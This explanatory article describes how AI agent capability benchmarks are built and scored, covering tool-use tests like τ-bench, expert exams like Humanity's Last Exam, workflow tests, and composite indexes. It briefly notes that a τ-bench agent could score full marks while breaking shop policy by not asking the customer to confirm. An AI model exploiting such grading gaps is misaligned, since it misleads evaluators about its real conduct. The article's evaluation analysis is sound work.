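# Measuring AI agents with expert-knowledge, tool-use and workflow tests together

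## What capability tests are and the three kinds compared here

Capability testing measures what an AI system can do by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they run on many systems to compare them. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and independent organisations rerun the tests under common conditions for buyers and policymakers. Most of the systems tested are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply.

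The benchmarks in use fall roughly into three kinds. Expert-knowledge tests consist of hard questions with known answers. Tool-use tests check whether a system operates software correctly and within the rules. Workflow tests require a finished piece of work, such as a report or a design, which graders judge. A system may do well on one kind and badly on another, so many evaluators now run a set of several benchmarks, called a portfolio, and compare the scores.

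### One task, from prompt to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service jobs, and one of its tasks has every part a benchmark needs. The task is set in an online shop with an invented database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's written policy allows one return or one exchange on a delivered order, not both. If only one is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to be told both amounts.

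A second language model plays the customer, Davis, from a short written instruction that the system under test never sees. The system under test gets the shop's policy and fifteen tools, which are functions it can call to read or change the database. It has to find the order, work out that returning the bottle would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, give Davis both figures, and file the return.

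Scoring needs no human judgment. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, in which the shop has a return request for that bottle on that order, with the refund going to a particular credit card, and nothing else has changed. The program also searches the system's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. This method is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that a system could still score 1 if it broke the shop's policy by filing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

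Evaluators repeat the procedure for all 115 shop tasks (another 50 concern an airline) and score the system by the share it solves. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, they often have the system attempt each task several times. They then report pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over the repeats. A system that solves 80, 84 and 82 of the 115 tasks on three runs has a pass@1 of 246 out of 345, or 71%.

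### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model alone could not do Davis's task. It can write that the return has gone through, but another program has to look up the order and change the record. That program is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. The harness sends the model the policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model replies with either a message for the customer or a request to run a tool, with the order number and other details filled in. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the job ends or the system hits a limit on steps, time or money.

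An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps in this way, using tools and seeing the results, instead of answering once. Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, draws the consequence for testing: whoever evaluates an agent evaluates "the harness and the model working together". (Engineers also speak of an evaluation harness, the separate software that launches the tests and collects the scores. Here the word always means the software around the model.)

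The same model can earn different scores depending on its instructions and harness. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, with longer instructions that told it to render its documents as images and check them for faults before submitting them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of its outputs that expert graders preferred to a professional's rose by 5 percentage points. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 in two harnesses on *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects. It completed 1.7% of the projects to a professional standard when working through a command line and 0.8% when using a mouse, keyboard and screenshots. That is about four projects against two, too few to show which harness is better, but a reader's impression of the model would depend on which figure they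 saw.

### An exam question, a changed record and a floor plan

A typical question on an expert-knowledge test concerns the pair of small oval bones that hummingbirds have in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The AI system must give the number of paired tendons that this bone supports. The question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled. The system usually gets only the question, with no search engine, and replies once. The answers are short and therefore easy to grade, but the same number can be written in different ways, such as a fraction or a decimal. Phan and colleagues therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, to decide whether the reply matches the known answer. On other benchmarks, LLM judges assess whole reports, which is much harder.

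Davis's water bottle is a tool-use task, and tests built on business software follow the same pattern, with more that can go wrong. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, has an agent work in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other office programs. The independent testing organisation Artificial Analysis explains how it scores the results in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each task has objectives the agent must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that meets three of four objectives scores 75% for the task, while one that meets all four but breaks a guardrail scores zero. In both cases the grading program checks the records, not the agent's own account of them. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports a successful booking, which counts only if the reservation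 exists in the database.

The task in a workflow test reads more like a client's email. In one project from the Remote Labor Index, the client supplied twelve files containing a scanned cadastral plan (the official drawing of a property), site photographs and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, some options for laying out the furniture, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. A professional had already done the job, and human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, shows what three models from 2026 delivered. Claude Fable 5 came closest, but its work was still not acceptable as a finished job. GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator,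 and a grader who looked only at the picture would have missed that the 3D model it should have been based on was malformed.

Workflow tests need other grading methods, because comparing databases can't grade work such as a floor plan. One method is a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria that a grader checks the work against. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, about thirteen per task. Artificial Analysis has an LLM judge each criterion separately and counts an answer as correct only if it meets all of them. Rubrics suit work whose requirements someone can write down in advance. Mazeika and colleagues tried them on freelance projects but gave them up, because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

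Another method is to compare two pieces of work and judge which is better. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn many such comparisons into one number per system. The gap between two ratings gives the odds that the higher-rated system wins, which on the usual scale are 10 to the power of the gap divided by 400. A system rated 1,200 therefore beats one rated 1,000 about 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

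Small gaps in Elo ratings mean little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models of the four leading companies rated between 1,481 and 1,503 on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous replies. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. Elo ratings are also relative unless someone fixes a reference point. Mazeika and colleagues set the human professional at 1,000, and the best agent of 2025 rated 509 on that scale.

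| | Expert-knowledge test | Tool-use test | Workflow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system gets | A question, sometimes with an image | A request, written rules, and tools that read and change records | A brief, input files and a computer to work on |
| What the test checks | One short answer | The final state of the records, including what should have stayed the same | The finished files |
| How grading works | An LLM judge or a text match against the known answer | A program compares the records | Experts or LLM judges use a rubric, paired comparisons or an overall verdict |
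| What it costs to run | One reply and one short judging call per question | Often dozens of replies per task; grading costs almost nothing | From a few dollars to $150 of computing per project, plus half an hour to several hours of people's time where people grade |

The figures in the last row vary widely between benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench with up to 50 turns on each of 657 tasks, so a full run could take up to 32,850 model replies, with no added cost for a judge. For the Remote Labor Index, an agent's deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to produce in 2025. By 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each project up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, to avoid understating what the models could do.

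Human graders cost more than computing. An evaluation in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average, and up to three people looked at each project. Reviewing one GDPval deliverable took an expert 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues price at $86. They collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 reviews per model, which would cost about $170,000 at that price. The 109-minute average covers only a grader's first look at a task, so the actual cost may have been lower, but few organisations could afford to repeat the exercise for every new model.

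### How testing moved from exams to work

Benchmarks become less useful over time, which explains much of their history. One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training text. The common defence is a private test set, made up of tasks or answers that the makers keep unpublished so that nobody can train a model on them. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and publish ten so that outsiders can see what the work looks like. Readers therefore have to take the quality of the other 230 on trust. Patwardhan and colleagues published more, 220 of their 1,320 tasks, which lets anyone run those tasks but also train on them.

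Keeping test questions secret does not prevent saturation caused by improving models. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. In early 2026, Stanford HAI found that the fifteen leading models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a well-known exam, all scored between 87% and 91.2%. Tool-use tests are approaching saturation too. The best model that Yao and colleagues tried in 2024 solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. By May 2026, *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* reported 91.3% and 83.3%, using a method that learns better instructions for a model. A score of 91% on a test of 115 tasks leaves only about ten tasks on which a stronger system could do better.

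Early capability tests were mostly exams. MMLU, from 2020, set multiple-choice questions across a broad range of academic subjects, and by the start of 2025 the leading models answered more than 90% of them correctly. GPQA followed in 2023 with graduate-level science questions designed to resist a web search. By the end of 2025, models had reached or approached the human baseline on its hardest portion. Agent tests developed over the same period. SWE-bench (2023) used real problem reports from software projects, and τ-bench and OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, followed in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, the best score on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Stanford HAI describes 2025 as the year in which agents moved from answering questions to completing tasks.

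GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both released in October 2025, test AI on whole pieces of professional work. In their first results, experts rated the best model's output on GDPval's self-contained office tasks as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time, while the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had raised that score to 15.8%. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro and two other familiar tests from its index to make room for tasks closer to paid work.

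## Why one benchmark is not enough

Which tests belong in a portfolio depends on how the scores will be used. Most portfolios serve one of three purposes: picking a model for a job, tracking progress over time, or deciding whether a system has crossed a safety threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for extra safeguards. A portfolio built for one purpose can mislead people who use it for another.

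### What the scores are for

A buyer choosing a model wants to know its price and how it does on tests that resemble the work. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis published indexes for six fields, including finance, law and medicine. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* explains that the firm drew the skills for each field from O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and weighted each skill by how often the field needs it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first in all six. Below it, the ranking changed from field to field, and prices differed far more than scores. In the strategy and operations index, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.03. A firm with 10,000 such tasks a month would pay $34,800 for Fable 5 and $300 for DeepSeek. Whether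 the 12 points justify the difference depends on how much a failed task costs the firm, which no index measures.

Forecasters need a measure that stays comparable for years, even as individual tests become too easy for new models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to provide one. The index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. An old and a new model can be compared even if they share no test, because models released between them connect the two through overlapping sets of tests. GPT-3.5 (March 2022) scores about 119 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) about 154.

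A safety team needs to know the most a system can do in one dangerous skill, and an average over law, spreadsheets and physics can hide that. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, the same score that Artificial Analysis (2026) had given its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, two days earlier. But Astra did much better on security tests. According to the software developer Simon Willison, it scored 100% on ExploitBench against Sol's 78.5%, 42.4% on ExploitGym against 30.3%, and 99.2% against 68.7% on a test of taking compiled programs apart, with four attempts allowed.

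### How a single test misleads

A test can distinguish between systems only over a certain range of ability. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to each benchmark, an improvement that lifts one model from 50% to 73% lifts a model already at 98% only to 99%. Scores on several hard tests had reached the flat top of that curve by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench. The perfect score is a particular problem for safety teams, because ExploitBench can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. By contrast, the Remote Labor Index was so hard for the agents of 2025 that it could hardly rank those below the best one.

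Each test also covers a narrow skill, and the leading models rank differently from one skill to another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results from the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, GPT-6 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 65.5% to 61.2%. On the office workflows of AutomationBench, Carbon beat Astra by 53.9% to 41.4%. Fable 5.2 came first on the programming test and second on the workflows. A company that wanted to automate its sales records but read only the programming result would choose Astra over Carbon, even though Carbon scored 12.5 points higher on office workflows.

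The harness can matter more than the model. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon, Carbon's successor, scored 12.8% on the programming test SWE-sweep in a simple public harness and 39.0% in Google's own harness, Antigravity. Settings also affect scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 43 on the current version of the company's index at the lowest reasoning effort, 52 at medium (the default) and 57 at the highest. More effort does not always help. Neon scored 33.4% on the long documents of GDP.pdf at high effort and 28.0% at the setting above it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A buyer whose harness or settings differ from the tester's may therefore see quite different results.

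Finally, a score becomes less meaningful once developers work towards it. Companies now cite the Artificial Analysis index when they launch a model, so they have reason to train for the tests in it. Artificial Analysis has responded by raising the weight of private test sets from 20% of the index to 40%, and then to 45%, within about a week in September 2026. Developers can still train on thousands of similar tasks, which may make a model much better at that kind of task but little better at the work it is meant to represent.

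### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

When Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis used three versions of its index in about a week to compare Astra with its main rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Fable led by 66 to 61, then by 57 to 55, and then the two tied at 53.

Artificial Analysis (2026) had a reason for each change to its tests, but together the changes erased a five-point lead even though the models stayed the same. For version 4.2, the firm removed GPQA Diamond, a science exam, as saturated, and added GDP.pdf and its own AA-Briefcase, which sets multi-week office projects. For version 4.3, it moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a command line, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench.

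| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Index version 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| Index version 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| Index version 4.3 | 53 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.1% | 52.0% |
| GDP.pdf | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| AutomationBench, all objectives met and no guardrail broken | 41.6% | 32.1% |
| AA-Briefcase | Behind | Ahead |
| SciCode, a test of scientific programming | Behind | Ahead |
| Cost per index task | $3.26 | $7.63 |

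Some of these gaps are uncertain. Artificial Analysis ran each model three times on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, and Astra succeeded on 117 of its 198 attempts, compared with 103 for Fable. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about five percentage points, so a seven-point lead is weak evidence at best. Astra's 33.2% on GDP.pdf dates from 4 September. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 31%.

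Astra and Fable tie mostly because of how the index weights its tests. Terminal-Bench and GDP.pdf each count for 10% of version 4.3, so Astra's seven-point leads on them add about 1.4 points to its index score. Fable made up the difference on other tests, including AA-Briefcase (15%) and SciCode (10%). If Artificial Analysis had given AA-Briefcase 10% and Terminal-Bench 15%, Astra would have come out ahead.

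The rows below the index scores are more useful to a buyer than the tie. A company that wants an agent to run its servers has some reason to choose Astra, which also cost less than half as much as Fable. A consultancy that needs long reports drawn from thousands of files has some reason to pay for Fable. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor. It took 24 turns per task, against 60 for Fable, so part of its low cost may come from doing less.

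The tie lasted only until the next releases. Version 5 of the index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on it, so a chart that joined its scores across versions would show them falling and then recovering, though the model had not changed. Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and on 18 November Gemini 4 Neon entered at 61, third behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis also keeps a separate index for programming agents, which runs each model in a harness such as its developer's own. Neon scored 59 there and Fable 5.2 scored 58, both at the second-highest effort setting or its equivalent, and Neon cost $6.86 per task against $15.47. A buyer who chose between these two programming agents by the general index alone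 would have paid more than twice as much per task for a model that scored no higher on programming.

### Four measures of whether progress sped up

Forecasters have the same trouble over years. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers asked whether AI had begun to improve faster, and they used four measures to find out:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
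- the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a particular date. They judged the curves by their predictions, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed later scores. Then they added the next model and repeated the test. They mainly compared the curves by their average error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting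 only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates the pace at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the others. A single straight line best described the fourth measure, WeirdML V2.

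Three of the four measures show acceleration, but those three are not independent. The mathematics index and the ECI both draw on FrontierMath and on a set of mock competition problems, so improvement on those problems counts twice. Epoch also points out that the three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks automatically and have put great effort into doing so. WeirdML V2 allows a model five submissions and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on those conditions. Acceleration may therefore be confined to the skills developers chose to train. WeirdML V2 may also have too little data to show a change, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

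The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration on the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration on METR's measure in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, which fits the second date better. A forecaster using only one of these measures would have had a clear answer about whether, when and by how much progress sped up, without knowing that another measure gave a different answer.

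### The case for one number

The disagreements described so far mostly concern models released within months of each other, or the slope of a trend. Across models released over a longer period, benchmarks largely agree. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. With correlations this high, running tests of both types may seem unnecessary.

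Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, which covered 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible. The first sum accounted for about half the variation. Its large weights were all positive, and the weights were similar in size, so it roughly measures how well a model does across the benchmarks. The second sum accounted for much less, and was only borderline distinguishable from what random data of the same shape would produce.

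The second sum is high for models that do well on agent tasks, such as OSWorld's computer work, but badly on video questions and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch's author thinks Anthropic deliberately made its models this way by focusing on programming agents.

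Why one number captures so much is an open question, and Epoch offers two explanations. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever raises it improves them at everything. Or the skills may be separate, and developers may improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but a skill that nobody has trained would improve only if there were a single ability. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The flat trend on WeirdML V2 is also weak evidence for separate skills.

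The general factor explains half the variation, which is a lot for one number, but the other half remains unexplained. Some of that remainder is noise. The factor's true share could also be lower than half, because most models had taken only some of the tests. Epoch estimated the missing scores from similar entries, which tends to make scores look more alike than they are. Epoch also acknowledges a limit to the correlations. Any two tests that include models from both 2019 and 2025 will rank them in much the same order, because the newer models are better at nearly everything.

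That limit matters most to a buyer, who chooses among models released within a few months of each other. Those models have similar general ability, so a general index misses most of the remaining differences between them. A buyer can use the index to rule out models far below the top, then compare the remaining three or four on tests close to the job, with the effort setting and harness the company will use. Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply directly to every use.

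Forecasters have the best reason to rely on one number, because they ask about change over years, and the general factor dominates over that span. According to notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper by Ho and colleagues on which Epoch based the ECI, single benchmarks also predicted METR's time horizons less well than the combined index did. But the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on the ECI depends on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Whether progress accelerates also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every few months curves upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on the logarithmic scale Epoch uses. Forecasters should therefore say which scale a claim of acceleration refers to, and check the claim against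 a measure that developers have not trained for, such as WeirdML V2.

A large jump in a general index makes a jump in any one dangerous skill more likely, so it gives a safety team good reason to run more tests. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used an index of this kind, built from internal and public benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. But a dangerous skill can improve sharply while the index stays flat, as Astra's security scores showed. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on the ECI and still be very capable in its own field. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser in testing, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI supplies it only to approved security customers. Deciding whether such a model has crossed a threshold takes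 several hard tests of the skill in question, run with the strongest harness and settings available, because a weak set-up could make a dangerous model look safe.

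## Choosing tests of expert knowledge and reasoning

Exams are the cheapest tests in a portfolio, but a score's meaning depends on how the questions were selected. Humanity's Last Exam used an unusual selection method.

### Building Humanity's Last Exam

In autumn 2024 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI invited experts to send in questions that AI models could not answer. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone whose question made the final set was offered co-authorship. Half of the $500,000 in prize money therefore went to 50 questions, which gave specialists good reason to send one very hard problem instead of many ordinary ones.

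Every question needed a single, checkable answer that a quick web search would not find. The organisers gave each submission to leading models of the time and automatically rejected any question the models answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and that the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions. According to Epoch AI, experts then reviewed those questions in two rounds. The organisers kept 2,500.

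The organisers cleaned the set twice more in spring 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. Until 21 March, outsiders could report errors for a reward, and the organisers removed the questions these reports showed to be faulty. They also hand-checked questions that a model got wrong alone but right with a search tool, and removed those that a search answered easily. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. About 14% include an image.

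The exam also measures calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Evaluators ask the model to state its confidence in each answer, then group the answers by that confidence. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They square the gaps, average them over all answers and take the square root. A model that claimed 90% confidence on every question and got 8% right would have a calibration error of 82 points. Phan and colleagues found errors above 70 points in the models they tested, which got most questions wrong and were confident in most of their wrong answers. A company that wants a model to pass doubtful cases to a person should check calibration error before accuracy.

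### What the filter does to a score

The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. It could hardly have scored much higher, because the organisers had removed nearly every question that similar models could answer. On an unfiltered exam by the same experts on the same subjects, o1 would have scored far higher, so 8.3% is not an estimate of how much expert knowledge it had.

Filtering also makes early progress look faster than it is, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time and the organisers try it once on each. Half of those questions stay in the test, and on the next run the model gets half of the remaining ones right without having improved. Filtering also makes comparisons among models from the launch period unreliable, because a model with the same ability as those used for filtering, but different gaps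 in its knowledge, would score higher than they do. These effects cannot explain the later rise to 48.4%, which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached by February 2026.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. If a contributor's own answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question goes through. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 16%. Reviewers have to catch these errors, but a reviewer from a neighbouring specialism may find a wrong derivation plausible.

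The audit in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) started with 144 physics questions that had exact-match answers. Reviewers kept the 99 that needed several steps of physical reasoning and found that the official answers to 16 of them were wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the official answer to a question about metal fatigue assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. A physicist who made no mistakes would score about 84% on such a sample, and a model that scored much higher would probably have seen the official answers. Because the sample had only 99 questions, the true error rate for physics problems of this kind could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

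Zhai and colleagues audited the exam more widely and released the result in 2026 as HLE-Verified. *ODSA* (2026) describes the Gold subset of HLE-Verified as the 668 questions whose wording and answers both passed. The remaining questions are not all wrong, since an auditor can fail to confirm a correct answer, but a score based only on verified questions uses about a quarter of the exam. The experiments in *ODSA* excluded questions with images, which left 575, and used a random sample of 50. A score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

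Scores by subject deserve even more suspicion. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, ran 29 models on the text-only multiple-choice questions and applied item response theory, a statistical method that puts test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Their version gives a model of ability θ a 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) chance of answering correctly, where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A single general ability accounted for most of the pattern in the answers. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the answers' main components. After accounting for general ability, two chemistry questions were no more closely related than a chemistry question and a history question. A high chemistry subscore is therefore poor evidence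 that a model is good at chemistry in particular.

The same analysis suggests that these questions may separate the strongest models poorly. In its statistical model, the information a question gives about a test-taker is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is greatest when P is 50%, and falls to about a fifth of its maximum when P is 95%. An exam therefore needs many questions whose difficulty is close to the ability of the models it compares, however hard the questions look to people. Sharma and colleagues analysed only the multiple-choice questions, and the exact-match questions may separate the models better.

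### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since published a smaller edition, HLE-Diamond. They corrected and refined the original questions with help from research communities and kept 1,000, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge.

The original exam mixed recall questions with reasoning questions. One asks about Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, which a model can answer only if it knows the fact. Another asks about the forces on a block that slides along a rail with a rod attached, which a model can work out without having seen the answer. Even in physics, the audit above set aside 45 of 144 questions because they lacked multi-step reasoning. A search tool can supply a missing fact but does much less for a model that reasons badly, so the reasoning questions are the better guide for a buyer whose system will work with search or a company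 database.

IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that when Artificial Analysis added HLE-Diamond to its index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 37%. A 31-point gap on 1,000 questions is far too large to be due to chance. Two models that score around 65% need to differ by about four points on the whole test, or about six on either half, before the difference is fairly safe to treat as real. The true thresholds are somewhat lower because the models answer the same questions. Artificial Analysis reports a score for each half as well as the total, but a difference of two or three points on one half does not justify paying more for the higher-scoring model.

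HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with an image. Artificial Analysis gives a model that cannot accept images only the text of those questions and still scores it out of 1,000. Such a model would score 72.8% if it answered every other question correctly and none of these. The company's runs of the original exam used only the 2,158 text questions, so a text-only model can score much lower on the new exam than on the old one because of the image questions alone.

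### Narrower exams in science and mathematics

GPQA bases its difficulty on tests of people. On GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone earns 25%. The two human baselines let readers compare a model's GPQA score with human performance, which they can't do with a score on Humanity's Last Exam. The leading models passed both baselines long ago, and Artificial Analysis treats the exam as saturated.

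Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are numbers or other definite objects. A program can check the answers, and a model is very unlikely to guess them correctly. The hardest level, Tier 4, challenged models for a much shorter time than GPQA did, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored 98% on Tier 4.

The strongest models now do mathematics that goes beyond exams. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Progress on open problems like these is excellent evidence of ability, but the problems make awkward benchmarks because once a proof appears, nobody can test a second model on equal terms.

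CritPt v2 is a physics test of 70 research-level challenges. The model may run code on an offline computer, and it submits a number, a formula or a short program, which the test's own server grades. To keep the test hard, Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of the problems in its index. It dropped the other 30 because seven leading models had each solved them in all five attempts. This filter is gentler than the one behind Humanity's Last Exam because it removes a problem only when every model succeeds every time.

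For those seven models, the full-set score can be calculated exactly from the score on the hard subset. A model that scores h on the subset scores (30 + 40h)/70 on the full set, so 50% on the subset corresponds to 71% overall. Readers who saw only the subset score might think that the model fails half of research-level physics problems, and readers who saw only the full-set score would underrate the differences between models. GPT-6 Astra led on the subset in October.

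ARC-AGI-3 has little to do with expert knowledge. The system plays small puzzle games with no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. It is the only test here built mainly around learning from feedback, but it is saturated, since Astra scores 99.9%.

### Rewarding a model that declines to answer

On most exams a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a model should always guess. Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to change that incentive. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. A judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, with partial and unattempted answers counting as zero.

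Take a model that faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 60, and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40.

| | Guesses all 40 | Declines all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 0 |
| Net score | 40 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% |

Declining to answer raises the net score by 20 points even though it lowers accuracy by 10. A guess with probability p of being right changes the net score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing helps only when the model is more likely right than wrong. A model therefore does well if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, a skill that models lacked according to the calibration figures from Humanity's Last Exam.

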